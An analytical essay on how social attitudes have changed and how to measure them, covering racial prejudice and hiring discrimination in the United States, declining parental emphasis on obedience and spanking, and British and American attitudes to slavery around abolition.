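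Someone who approves of interracial marriage may still oppose affirmative action, dislike the idea of a Black son-in-law or turn away a Black job applicant. A decline in prejudice could therefore mean a change in people's principles (whether they think Black people should have equal rights), their policy views (whether they think the government should act against racial inequality), their feelings about Black people or their conduct toward them.

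The best-documented change is in the principles people endorse. *Interracial cooperation in the United States*, a report by Gallup and the American research institute Brookings, cites polls on whether white applicants should get preference over Black ones for jobs. The share of Americans who said they should fell from 45% in 1946 to 15% in 1963 and 3% in 1972, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations in 26 years.

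### Feelings, and ways to uncover hidden ones

More people object when a question is about their own family or friends. In 2021, all but 7% of white Americans told Gallup that they approved of Black–white marriages. In a poll of registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2024), 11% of white voters said they would be concerned if a close friend or family member married a Black person, and 16% of those with children said they would be concerned if their teenage child dated a Black person.

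*Prejudice, Bigotry, and Support for Compensatory Interventions to Address Black–White Inequalities* (Morgan, 2022) reports a similar figure from the GSS. Between 2014 and 2018, 16.5% of white respondents said they would oppose a close relative marrying a Black person, while 2.6% would oppose one marrying a white person. In the same surveys, 21% of white respondents rated white people as more intelligent than Black people, and 31% rated Black people as lazier than white people. Millions of Americans were therefore still willing to tell an interviewer they held such views.

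Some people may hold prejudiced views in private. According to Morgan, most public opinion researchers think that face-to-face interviews understate prejudice because of social desirability bias. Researchers have developed several methods to avoid this bias.

In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements on a list upset them, without saying which. A random half of the sample sees, say, three harmless statements, and the other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as a relative marrying a Black person. Suppose the first group finds 2.00 statements upsetting on average and the second group 2.15. The difference of 0.15 means about 15% of people object to such a marriage. If only 7% object when asked directly, about 8% of people are hiding their view.

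The anonymity makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each half and typical variation in the counts, chance can move the estimate by about 11 percentage points either way. An experiment of that size could detect lying by a quarter of the population, but could easily miss lying by 8%. The method also came into use decades after 1958, so it can't correct the first figure in Gallup's series.

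Implicit tests measure how fast a person can sort faces and words, first with Black faces and unpleasant words sharing one key, then with Black faces and pleasant words sharing it. Someone who is faster in the first task has a stronger association between Black people and unpleasant things. Reaction times are harder to fake than answers. Brookings reports that implicit attitudes to race and skin tone seem to have moved towards neutrality over the last decade. This is evidence that the change goes beyond what people say, but it covers only a small part of the period since 1958. Researchers also disagree about how well a person's score predicts behaviour.

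A third method hides race among other information. In 2025, Brookings and Gallup asked 4,883 adults to choose between two imaginary job candidates, seven times for a given job. The candidates were described by five characteristics drawn at random from a list of ten, which included race, experience, interview performance and intelligence. Race explained 4% to 5% of the variation in preferences, while interview performance explained 37% to 44%. Candidates described as Black did slightly better on average than those described as white.

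Brookings classed about 85% of respondents as race-neutral, 10% as preferring Black candidates and 5% as preferring white ones. The 85% is weak evidence of neutrality because it includes everyone whose preference was not statistically significant, and if race came up as often as the other characteristics, each person saw it in only three or four choices. The average tilt towards Black candidates is more reliable because it combines thousands of choices. But respondents could see the candidates' race, and some may have favoured the Black candidate to look fair.

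The survey also had a response rate of only 5%. Brookings advises readers to treat its figures on open discrimination as lower bounds.

### Racial resentment and the size of government

Some political scientists and psychologists, including David Sears and Donald Kinder, argued that as it became unacceptable to call Black people inferior, white people could express racial hostility by complaining instead that Black people demanded too much and tried too little. Sears and others called this "symbolic racism", and Kinder and Lynn Sanders later used the term "racial resentment".

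The usual scale asks whether people agree with four statements, which Morgan lists. People score higher if they agree that Black people should work their way up without special favours, as Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans did, or that Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder. They score lower if they agree that slavery and discrimination have made it hard for Black people to leave the lower class, or that Black people have received less than they deserve in recent years. Someone can score high without saying that Black people are inferior, so the scale may detect hostility that a direct question would miss.

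Critics object that it also catches conservatism. A person who opposes government favours for any group will agree with the first statement, whatever they feel about Black people. The answers of Black respondents in the GSS support part of this objection:

| Answer, 2014–2018 | White respondents | Black respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Would oppose a relative marrying a Black person | 16.5% | 2.6% |
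| Black people are lazier than white people | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| Inequality is due to Black people's lack of motivation | 39.6% | 42.8% |
| Black people should get no special favours | 66.3% | 46.2% |
| Opposes preference for Black people in hiring and promotion | 84.1% | 59.0% |
| Government has no special obligation to raise Black living standards | 52.8% | 13.9% |

A majority of Black respondents opposed preferential hiring, so opposition to it can't by itself be a sign of hostility to Black people. Black and white respondents gave nearly the same answers about motivation, which may reflect a widespread stereotype or a strong belief in individual effort among Americans of all kinds. Their answers differed far more on the marriage question.

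Defenders of the scale point out that its link with voting has grown. Among white voters in the GSS from 2010 to 2014, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 20-point higher probability of voting Republican. In 2016 and 2018, the difference was 25 points. According to Morgan, controlling for conservatism doesn't account for this growth, but conservatism could still explain part of a person's score.

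Morgan found that racial resentment among white adults fell by 0.33 standard deviations between 2012 and 2018. Opposition to measures that help Black people fell by 0.40, and open prejudice by 0.23. Little of this came from younger generations replacing older ones. The declines were larger on the political left, which widened the gap between the parties and made racial attitudes a better predictor of how people vote, even as resentment fell.

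Open prejudice and resentment fell together over those six years. This is evidence against the idea that hostility merely moved from one to the other, because resentment should then have risen or stayed level. However, white liberals may also have learned which responses to the statements on the resentment scale had become socially approved.

Answers to questions about policy depend heavily on wording. Brookings cites a 2019 poll in which 74% of Americans said employers should consider only qualifications, even if this meant less diversity. In 2021, 62% said they generally favoured affirmative action for racial minorities. By 2024, two thirds thought it mostly a good thing that the Supreme Court had ended the use of race in university admissions. Americans have largely agreed since the early 1970s that employers shouldn't prefer white applicants, but they haven't moved towards similar agreement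 on what the government should do about inequality.

### What employers do

Hiring experiments measure how employers behave without asking for their opinions. Researchers send employers fictitious applications with similar qualifications, usually under names that suggest the applicant's race, and count the callbacks. *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) combined 28 such experiments in the United States, with 55,842 applications for 26,326 positions. In the 24 experiments since 1989, white applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latinos.

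Discrimination against Black applicants had not declined in 25 years, though there was modest evidence of a decline for Latinos. Pager and her co-authors found that the result hardly changed when they accounted for the applicants' education and gender, the occupation, the local labour market and the study method. *Do black lives matter to employers?* describes a later trial in Boston and Philadelphia that found almost the same ratio before the killing of George Floyd in 2020. Employers responded to 24.5% of white applicants and 17.9% of similar Black applicants for entry-level jobs.

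Other countries show a similar lack of progress. Lincoln Quillian and John Lee combined 90 studies of hiring discrimination carried out between 1969 and 2019 in Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. They found that discrimination against non-white applicants had not changed on average across the six countries, according to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023).

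Such a gap can exist even if most employers are fair. In Boston and Philadelphia it was 6.6 points, so about seven in every hundred employers could have produced it by rejecting Black applicants they would have called if white. The trials show unequal treatment, but they can't show whether it came from dislike, because an employer may also treat a name as a sign of class or schooling. Brookings notes that the names most typical of Black Americans also tend to suggest that the applicant's parents had little education.

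The flat trend in hiring discrimination is harder to reconcile with the polls. Between 1991 and 2013, approval of interracial marriage rose by 39 percentage points, while Black applicants' disadvantage in hiring stayed about the same. Either attitudes changed less than poll answers did, or they hardly changed among the employers who discriminate, or those employers discriminate for reasons largely unrelated to the attitudes that changed.

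However, 24 of the 28 American experiments date from 1989 or later. By then, more than half of the 3.3-standard-deviation shift had happened, and for years almost nobody had told pollsters that white applicants should come first. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether discrimination fell between the 1940s and the 1970s, when opinion on fair hiring changed most.

### Marriages and friendships

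People's choice of partners did change. According to Brookings, the share of married couples who were interracial rose from 3% in 1980 to 10% in 2015. But marriages between Black and white people remained rare. Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* (2013) gives census counts of 167,000 such couples in 1980 and 558,000 in 2010, still less than 1% of all married couples.

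A more diverse population produces more mixed couples even if preferences stay the same. In the 2025 survey, about 35% of people under 30 who were married or in a long-term relationship had a partner of another race, compared with 14% of those aged 70 and over. Non-Hispanic white people make up 56% of Americans aged 18 to 29 and 78% of those aged 70 and over. If everyone else formed a single group and people chose partners at random within their age group, 49% of the younger group and 34% of the older group would have a partner from the other racial group. On this rough calculation, greater diversity alone would raise the share from 14% to about 20%. The rest of the difference suggests that younger people are more willing or more able to form mixed couples.

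Friendships remain much more divided by race. In the survey, 83% of Americans said race was not important at all when they choose friends. Yet Black adults in the survey lived in counties where 73% of people were not Black, and only 29% of their friends were not Black. Axios' *Survey* (2026) links this gap between what people say and who their friends are to residential and occupational segregation, which limits whom people meet. The gap may also arise because both Black and white people want friends with similar experiences, so it doesn't measure white prejudice alone.

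### How much of the change could be talk?

Some of the 94% may disapprove of interracial marriage without saying so. In 1958 the pressure ran the other way, and some of those who said they disapproved may have privately had no objection. The table below shows how far opinion would have moved under different assumptions about hidden views:

| Hidden approval in 1958 | Hidden disapproval in 2021 | True approval | Shift in standard deviations |
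|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4% to 94% | 3.3 |
| None | 10 points | 4% to 84% | 2.7 |
| None | 20 points | 4% to 74% | 2.4 |
| 10 points | 10 points | 14% to 84% | 2.1 |
| 20 points | 20 points | 24% to 74% | 1.3 |

Surveys could plausibly miss ten points of disapproval, since about ten points more white Americans object to an interracial marriage in their own family than to interracial marriage in general. For surveys to have missed twenty points of disapproval in 2021 and twenty points of approval in 1958, most people who disapproved in 2021 and five out of six who approved in 1958 must have lied. Even then, opinion would have moved about as far as it did on same-sex marriage. Concealment could explain a large part of the change of 3.3 standard deviations, but it would take an implausible amount of lying to explain most of it.

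If people became less willing to admit to prejudice, that would also be a change in norms, the shared rules about what others will approve of. In 1958, Americans could tell a stranger that they disapproved of interracial marriage and expect the stranger to agree. People who hide that view today may have kept the same values, but they expect disapproval because the people around them have changed or seem to have changed.

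Such a norm affects behaviour as well as survey answers. Brookings argues that people who want to seem unprejudiced in a survey will usually want to seem so at work too, unless they are anonymous or unaccountable. Employers rarely have to give a reason for leaving an application unanswered, which may help explain why discrimination persisted in hiring trials while people stopped defending it in polls.

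## How far has the demand for obedience from children declined?

People are less likely to conceal their views in surveys on child-rearing than in surveys on race, because few have ever been ashamed of wanting obedient children. The child-rearing surveys also start earlier. In 1924, eleven years before Gallup's first polls, the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd asked mothers in Muncie, Indiana, which qualities they most wanted their children to have.

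### "Middletown" in 1924 and 1978

The Lynds called Muncie "Middletown" in their book about the city. They gave 141 married women a list of fifteen qualities and asked each to pick the three most important. In 1978, Theodore Caplow and his colleagues put the same list to 333 women there. The sociologist Duane Alwin (1988), in *Historical Changes in Parental Orientations to Children*, compares the two surveys:

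| Among the three most important | 1924 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict obedience | 45% | 17% |
| Loyalty to the church | 50% | 22% |
| Good manners | 31% | 23% |
| Independence | 25% | 76% |
| Tolerance | 6% | 49% |
| Social-mindedness | 13% | 27% |

The last two figures for 1978 are averages of his separate figures for the working and business classes. The list defined independence as the ability to think and act for oneself, tolerance as respect for opposing opinions, and social-mindedness as a sense of responsibility for the less fortunate. (Alwin's text gives independence a starting point of 16%, but in his table that is what the women of 1924 recalled of their own mothers.)

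On the bell-curve assumption, obedience and church loyalty each fell by about 0.8 standard deviations in 54 years, while independence rose by 1.4. Tolerance rose by about 1.5, but only eight women chose it in 1924, so a few more would have changed the estimate noticeably. Each woman could choose only three qualities, so a mother who left out strict obedience did not necessarily reject it.

The 1924 percentages have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the Lynds did not draw their sample by modern methods. Business-class women also made up only 26% of the 1924 sample, compared with 58% of the women whose class Alwin reports in 1978. They favoured independence more than the other women did in both years. But if the 1978 sample had had the 1924 class mix, about 71% would still have chosen independence.

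*Social Change in Middletown* estimates that only one in three of the high-school students surveyed in 1977 had grandparents among the students surveyed in 1924, so the two surveys mostly compare different families. The article stresses continuity and says that parents and their adolescent children still agreed on basic values.

Both surveys also asked women how their own mothers would have chosen. By their accounts, 64% of mothers in the 1890s and 44% in the 1940s would have chosen strict obedience. If these recollections are accurate, support for strict obedience fell before 1924, held steady for twenty years and then fell steeply. Alwin is cautious about these answers because adults' memories of their parents may be biased.

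### From autonomy to hard work

Surveys elsewhere agree with the Muncie results up to the early 1970s. People in the Detroit area ranked five things for a child to learn. "To obey" came second in 1958, third in 1971 and fourth in 1983, while thinking for oneself came first each time.

The national evidence is more disputed. In 1964, about 48% of American fathers put obeying parents among the three most desirable qualities on a list of thirteen. In the mid-1970s, about 30% of adults in the General Social Survey (GSS) did so. Melvin Kohn, the sociologist who led the 1964 study, called the apparent change in values an artefact. His survey asked fathers about one particular child aged 3 to 15. The GSS parents he compared them with had somewhat older children and answered about children of no stated age, so they naturally put less weight on obedience and more on maturity.

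Alwin (1989), in *Changes in Qualities Valued in Children in the United States*, replies that most of the qualities that gained support are also associated with self-direction, and that the local surveys had shown the same shift. Kohn's objection doesn't apply to the Detroit results, which came from asking the same question each time. But Alwin found little clear change after the early 1970s, and counts on the General Social Survey's *obeys* page even show a small rise, from 28% in 1973 to 34% in 1983.

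The GSS began using the Detroit list in 1986. Demo Memo's *What's the Most Important Thing Children Should Learn?* (2021), a blog post, reports the results for 1986 and 2018, and Demo Memo's *What Should Children Learn?* (2022) adds those for 2021:

| Most important for a child to learn | 1986 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To think for himself or herself | 51% | 42% | 47% |
| To obey | 23% | 10% | 6% |
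| To work hard | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| To help others | 14% | 21% | 21% |
| To be well liked or popular | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1% |

Measured in standard deviations, the fall from 10% to 6% in three years is half as large as the fall over the previous 32 years. The survey's move to the web in 2021 probably accounts for some of the recent fall.

Hard work gained the most support in these years, while independent thinking lost support along with obedience. A study by Nomaguchi and Milkie, described in The Society Pages, found the same pattern, contrary to a popular complaint that parents had stopped caring about effort. The Detroit surveys had already shown support for hard work rising. *Temporal Changes in Individualism and Their Ramification in Japan* cites a rise in support for independence among Americans between 1981 and 2006, but on a different list of qualities. GSS respondents name the single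 most important quality, while respondents to this other question named all the qualities they considered important, so someone who had come to care more about hard work could still name independence too.

Surveys that don't ask people to rank virtues find far more support for obedience. In 1994 the General Social Survey asked whether "obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn", and 80% agreed. Voxdash's *Obedience and respect for authority most important virtues children should learn* (2022) reports that 60% agreed with the same statement in a large survey of mostly European countries. That survey offered a neutral answer, which a fifth of people chose, and 75% of the rest agreed. Most people evidently still approve of obedience, even though few rank it first.

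### Age and country

In Britain, older people also came to value obedience less. HuffPost UK's *Brits Don't Want To Raise Obedient Children Anymore* reports World Values Survey (WVS) figures for the generation born before the Second World War. In 1999, 56% of them called obedience an especially important quality for children, but only 24% did in 2022, a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations. Poorer members of this generation will have died sooner, which may have lowered the 2022 figure somewhat. Ageing is an unlikely explanation, because people in most European cohorts came to care more about conformity as they aged. UK Values, the British study's own site, reports that every generation now values obedience much less than it once did.

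Alwin also used a 1985 survey in four countries that asked how important it was for schools to teach respect for authority. Older people rated it higher than younger people did in West Germany, Britain and Italy, but the differences between countries were larger. West Germans aged 65 to 74 gave it an average rating of 2.4, while Americans aged 18 to 24 gave it 3.2. The gap between young and old could be an effect of age, but the researcher Karl-Heinz Reuband told Alwin that German surveys since the early 1950s showed the same trend away from obedience.

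### Spanking: what people approve of and what they do

According to HuffPost Canada (2015), the share of GSS respondents who agreed that it is sometimes necessary to discipline a child with "a good, hard spanking" fell from 84% in 1986 to 70% in 2014. Deseret News' *Which Americans support spanking kids?* (2021) puts the figure for 2018 at 66%. Agreement dropped in the late 1980s and the 1990s, then stayed between 68% and 72% in the decade up to 2014, according to the Portland Press Herald. In another poll, the American Family Survey, approval fell from 54% in 2015 to 47% in 2021, with weekly churchgoers and conservatives well above the average.

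Fewer parents now say that they spank their children. HowStuffWorks' *Spanking Has Declined Sharply in the U.S. in Last 25 Years* describes a study of 35-year-old parents with children aged 2 to 12. The share who reported spanking fell from 50% in 1993 to 35% in 2017. The parents were the same age in both years, so ageing can't explain the fall.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Shift in standard deviations | Per decade |
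|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict obedience among top three (Muncie) | 45% (1924) | 17% (1978) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "To obey" most important (GSS) | 23% (1986) | 10% (2018) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Spanking sometimes necessary (GSS) | 84% (1986) | 66% (2018) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Parents aged 35 who spank | 50% (1993) | 35% (2017) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All four measures fell at less than half the speed at which support for same-sex marriage rose.

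Whether parents approve of spanking is a poor guide to whether they do it. Many who approve never spank, while others do so against their own judgement. The sociologist Murray Straus, in *The Primordial Violence* (2014), cites a survey of 1,000 parents in Northern Ireland, most of whom disliked physical discipline although many still used it. He maintains that almost all American parents of toddlers spank them. Other estimates are lower and vary with the child's age. Prevent Child Abuse America's *2021 Physical Punishment Report* cites research in which 49% of children under ten, and over 60% of those aged three and four, had been physically punished.

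Worldwide, physical punishment of children is also more common than the belief that it is necessary. UNICEF estimated in June 2024 that about 330 million children under five, or roughly half, were regularly physically punished at home. Only slightly more than a quarter of mothers and other main caregivers said such punishment was necessary to bring up a child properly.

### Did Sweden's ban change opinion?

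In 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children. The ban itself carried no penalty, and the government publicised it widely. The share of Swedes who considered corporal punishment necessary fell from 53% in 1965 to 35% in 1971, about 26% around the time of the ban, and 11% in 1994. The Canadian psychologist Joan Durrant, in *Evaluating the Success of Sweden's Corporal Punishment Ban* (1999), counted the low level of support among the law's achievements. Julian Roberts, a criminologist, objected a year later that there was no sign the ban had caused the change, because support had been falling long before it.

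The polls favour Roberts's account of the timing. Support fell by about 0.7 standard deviations in the fourteen years before the ban and by 0.6 in the fifteen years after it. A large effect from the law should have sped up the decline, unless the decline would otherwise have slowed as support approached zero. The question was also worded differently in the 1994 survey, so the later fall is less certain.

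Sweden's 1979 ban on hitting children came late in a longer reform. The country had already removed parents' right to hit their children from its criminal code in 1957 and from its family law in 1966. Public opinion may have followed those earlier changes, prompted them, or both. There are no comparable polls from before 1957, so nobody can tell whether opinion or the law changed first.

### Why parents came to ask for less obedience

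Schooling is the best supported of the proposed causes. Educated people value autonomy in children more and obedience less, and education levels rose throughout the century. Alwin found that this explained some of the national change between 1964 and 1984. It can't explain the whole pattern, because the best-educated cohorts did not always value obedience least. In the mid-1970s, 22% of Americans aged 16 to 24 put obedience among their top three qualities for a child. Ten years later, when that cohort was 25 to 34 and many had become parents, 32% did, although they were no less educated than before.

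Kohn's own explanation is that people whose jobs require initiative want their children to think for themselves, while people who take orders all day see obedience as useful. Class differences fit this explanation. In a 1989 survey cited by Trinity University, Americans who called themselves lower class were seven times as likely as those who called themselves upper class to put obedience first.

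The move from factories to offices accounts for only part of the change, however. In Detroit between 1958 and 1983, the average rank of "to obey" (with 5 as the top rank) fell from 3.43 to 2.97 in the working class and from 2.81 to 2.62 in the business class. Alwin describes these shifts as uniform, but the working-class fall is more than twice as large. By his figures, the growth of the business class accounts for only about an eighth of the overall fall. The rest happened within the two classes, perhaps partly because the jobs themselves had changed. Georgetown University describes a similar idea in later research, that if rich and poor parents both come to believe that a good living requires a degree or specialised skills, both will value independent thinking and hard work above obedience.

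Smaller families could also reduce the demand for obedience, since parents with one or two children can give each more attention and need less household discipline, but the evidence is thin. Alwin treats falling birth rates as a sign that parents valued each child more, which would make them as much a result of the change as a cause. In the United States, birth rates were similar in 1986 and 2018, while the share of people putting obedience first fell by more than half.

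American Catholics had valued obedience in children more than Protestants did, but Alwin found that their views changed fastest, which he links to the reforms of the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s. In the national data, Catholics born after the Great Depression were an important source of change. In *Who Values the Obedient Child Now?*, Starks and Robinson (2005) date the convergence of Catholic and Protestant views to between 1958 and 1991, and by the 1980s views differed more within each group than between the two. Catholics are only about a quarter of Americans, so their convergence with Protestants explains less than half of the national decline. According to Religion News Service, support for obedience is now highest in evangelical and historically Black Protestant churches.

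### Less obedience at home, less deference elsewhere?

Neil Nevitte's *The Decline of Deference* (1996) compares World Values Survey answers from 1981 and 1990 in Canada and other rich countries. He found that people had become less deferential in the family, at work and in politics, and that those who favoured more equal relations in one of these areas tended to favour them in the others. One explanation is that people learn at home how to treat authority and then treat it the same way elsewhere.

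His evidence supports the link better than it supports that explanation. Education could make people less deferential in all three spheres at once, and people who gain a say at work may later loosen the rules at home. Childhood experience also doesn't easily explain the British figures, because people born before the war mostly grew up when parents expected obedience, yet they stopped demanding it in old age.

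Americans' confidence in military leaders grew over the decades in which they stopped putting obedience first, so deference has not declined towards every kind of authority.

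## How did attitudes to slavery change before and after abolition?

Nobody surveyed ordinary people's attitudes to slavery while it was legal in the United States or the British Empire, so historians rely on documents, nearly all of them written by free people. They have no equivalent of the Muncie survey of 1924, which recorded what ordinary mothers wanted for their children.

### Whose views the documents record

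Critics of slavery were rare among published philosophers and theologians, and the economic historian Robert Fogel wrote that slavery stood above criticism for three thousand years. But more than four fifths of Jamaica's population was enslaved in the early 1830s, so "people then accepted slavery" is unlikely to describe most Jamaicans. *Abolition* (2009), a history by Seymour Drescher, cites an estimate of 1.15 million enslaved people in the British Empire in 1814, which is more than the number of Britons who signed that year's petitions against the slave trade.

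Some enslaved people left testimony. In 1777 Prince Hall and other Black residents of Massachusetts told its legislature that they had a natural right to freedom. Olaudah Equiano's autobiography, published in 1789 and included in UK Parliament's *Key dates*, describes his enslavement as a child. Mary Prince, born into slavery in Bermuda, dictated her life story in London and insisted that all slaves wanted to be free. Such accounts are few, and abolitionists helped edit and publish many of them. In the 1930s the US government paid writers to interview more than 2,000 formerly enslaved people. Most of the interviewers were white, and interviewees tended to describe slavery more mildly to them than to Black interviewers.

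People could also want to be free without condemning slavery in general. Equiano helped to buy and oversee enslaved workers for a plantation in Central America in 1776, years before he campaigned for abolition. Escapes and revolts show that people rejected their own enslavement, but they are weaker evidence of what those people thought of slavery as an institution. A free farmer who left no record of his opinion may have approved of slavery, objected to it, or never thought about it.

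### Critics from Aristotle to the Quakers

In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argues that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves. He also reports the opposing view, that only law makes one man a slave and another free, so slavery rests on force and is unjust. He doesn't name its supporters, but one may have been the orator Alcidamas, who, according to an ancient commentator, said that nature has made nobody a slave. Aristotle evidently took the objection seriously, since he concedes that war can enslave people who are not natural slaves. Nobody knows how many Greeks shared the objection.

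In a sermon of about 380, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, attacked owners who boasted of buying slaves. He argued that God had made human beings free and in his own image, so no price could match their worth. Historians disagree about whether he wanted slavery to end or mainly condemned the owners' pride. No movement against slavery followed, and churches went on owning slaves for centuries.

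In 1688 four Quakers of German and Dutch origin in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery. They appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. Their local meeting referred the protest to a higher one, which sent it on to the yearly meeting for the region. The yearly meeting declined to judge the matter. The historian Jean Soderlund estimates that about 70% of the yearly meeting's leaders owned slaves around 1700, compared with about 10% in the mid-1750s.

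In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and in 1776 it told local meetings to expel members who refused to free theirs. A small religious society that already taught human equality took 88 years, or nearly three generations, to get from the Germantown protest of 1688 to a rule against owning slaves. Its records are better evidence of attitudes than a philosopher's book because they cover both conduct and doctrine. But Quakers were a small minority, and members who disagreed could leave.

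### British petitions as a rough poll

Petitions to Parliament are the nearest thing to a poll on slavery. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, count at least 12,124 of them up to 1833. The four biggest campaigns compare as follows:

| Year | Main demand | Petitions | Signatures | Share of men over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | End the British slave trade | about 100 | over 100,000 | about 3% |
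| 1792 | End the British slave trade | 519 | 400,000 | about 13% |
| 1814 | Stop France from reviving its slave trade | at least 800 | about 750,000 | about 20% |
| 1833 | Free the enslaved people in British colonies | about 4,700 | nearly 1.25 million | about 20% |

The signature figures for 1788 come from UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*, and those for 1792 from Oldfield's *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (1998). The first two shares are rough estimates that assume Britain then had about three million men over 15. The 1833 count comes from the July 1833 Monthly Repository, a Unitarian magazine digitised by NCSE (an online edition of nineteenth-century periodicals). Its average of 263 signatures per petition implies a total of about 4,700 petitions.

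The 20% is Drescher's estimate, but Figueroa and Fouka report it both as a share of men over 15 and as a share of all adults. Only the share of men fits the magazine's count. Britain had roughly ten million people over 15 in 1833, so a fifth of them would have been two million. Even a fifth of men is probably a little high, because women also signed in 1833 and some people signed more than one petition.

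The number of petitions against the slave trade reflects organisation as well as opinion. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, describes the 1788 campaign as relatively closed and run mostly by men in regular contact with the London committee. The committee's first list of contacts included only one person in Scotland, and few Scottish petitions arrived. In 1792 Scotland sent 185 of the 519 petitions, according to the National Library of Scotland. It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* credits this largely to a three-month tour by William Dickson, an agent of the London committee. The increase probably came from asking more Scots to sign rather than from a change in their values over four years.

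The campaigns also asked for different things. Huzzey points out in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* that even Caribbean slave-owners could support the demand of 1814, since it would hurt their French competitors. In Plymouth, the town he studied, leading abolitionists of the 1820s asked for better treatment and gradual abolition, probably because this would attract more support. About the same share of men signed in 1814 and 1833, but those who signed in 1833 were asking Britain itself to give something up.

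Social desirability bias probably affected petitions too. Huzzey found that the men who called Plymouth's meetings often saw their names printed and distributed, much as charity donors did. He adds that historians can't simply check who signed the petitions, because routine clearances and the fire that burned down Parliament in 1834 destroyed nearly all the originals.

People who did not sign can't be counted as supporters of slavery, because many lived where nobody brought them a petition. Local support could be far higher than the national figures suggest. In Manchester, the 1788 petition had 11,000 signatures, a fifth of the town's population. If only men over 15 signed, and they made up a third of the inhabitants, about 60% of them signed. Some people actively opposed abolition. Drescher's notes to *The Breakthrough 1787–92* mention Liverpool carpenters who discussed pulling down abolitionists'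 houses, and a newspaper letter claiming 4,580 names on a counter-petition. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* confirms that planters, merchants and ship owners also petitioned against abolition.

### Did the public's values change, or did power change hands?

In *Capitalism and antislavery*, Drescher (1986) concludes that for the first time in history, people who were not enslaved, including working men and women, played a decisive part in ending slavery. He argues against Eric Williams, who held that Britain gave up slavery as its sugar colonies became less important to its economy, and David Brion Davis, who linked abolition to the outlook of rising industrialists, whose businesses depended on free labour.

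Figueroa and Fouka find some support for both economic and ideological explanations of abolition. Places that industrialised more sent more antislavery petitions, and in 1833 members of Parliament with industrial interests were more likely to vote against the slave-owners. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests. But economic interest doesn't explain everything, since members with noble titles were less often tied to slavery than merchants but were also less favourable to abolition. Industrialists also used more words about harm and fairness than other members, even in debates on other subjects.

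If this account is right, part of the change came from power shifting to people who already had different values, so slavery could lose its legal protection without a matching change in anyone's views. Figueroa and Fouka also found no sign that support for abolition in a member's constituency influenced his vote. This weakens the case that petitions decided the outcome by frightening individual members, though petitions may still have forced Parliament to consider abolition.

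Votes in Parliament are an even worse substitute for a poll. The Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade by 163 to 88 in 1791 and supported it by 283 to 16 in 1807. If these votes were survey answers, the rise in support from 35% to 95% would be a shift of 2.0 standard deviations in sixteen years, almost three times as fast as the change on same-sex marriage. But many members missed each vote, elections replaced others between the two votes, and the government backed the bill in 1807.

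### What did Britain pay?

Conviction is easier to believe when it is expensive. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, along with about 5,000 lives, most of them lost to disease. The financial estimate has these parts:

| Loss | Share of national income per year |
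|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave-owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| The slave trade itself and its supplies | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |

These items add up to 1.95%, although Kaufmann and Pape give a total of 1.78%. The difference equals the last item, so they may have left it out. Either way, about three quarters of the cost is business that Britain gave up. How much of that was a real loss depends on what the same ships, workers and money could have earned elsewhere. The first three items, which fell directly on the government's budget, come to 0.22%. Rich countries spent a similar share, 0.23%, on untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

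Parliament also didn't agree to this price in 1807. Supporters expected other countries to follow quickly, but most didn't, so later votes to keep paying are better evidence. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of attempts in Parliament to end the naval patrols off West Africa. Gwee and Tan found that members voted to keep the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

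Kaufmann and Pape doubt that concern for Africans was the abolition movement's main motive. They argue that the religious Dissenters at its core wanted above all to cleanse British society of corruption, and that the slave trade was one target among several. Britain's opposition to slavery also had limits. The £20 million in compensation went to slave-owners, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. In 1846 Parliament voted to phase out the higher duties on slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba.

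### The proslavery turn in the American South

In the American South, opinion shifted toward defending slavery. Around 1800 many slaveholding politicians, including Thomas Jefferson, called slavery an evil but said they could not safely end it. In 1827 the abolitionist Benjamin Lundy counted 130 antislavery societies in the United States, 106 of them in slave states, but hardly any of the Southern societies survived the 1830s. After Nat Turner's revolt in 1831, Virginia's legislature debated gradual emancipation and rejected it. By 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina was calling slavery "a positive good".

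Slavery had meanwhile become more profitable as cotton spread west. The enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Churches that had criticised slavery softened their opposition. In 1784 American Methodists told members to free their slaves, but they soon suspended the rule, and the church split over slavery in the 1840s.

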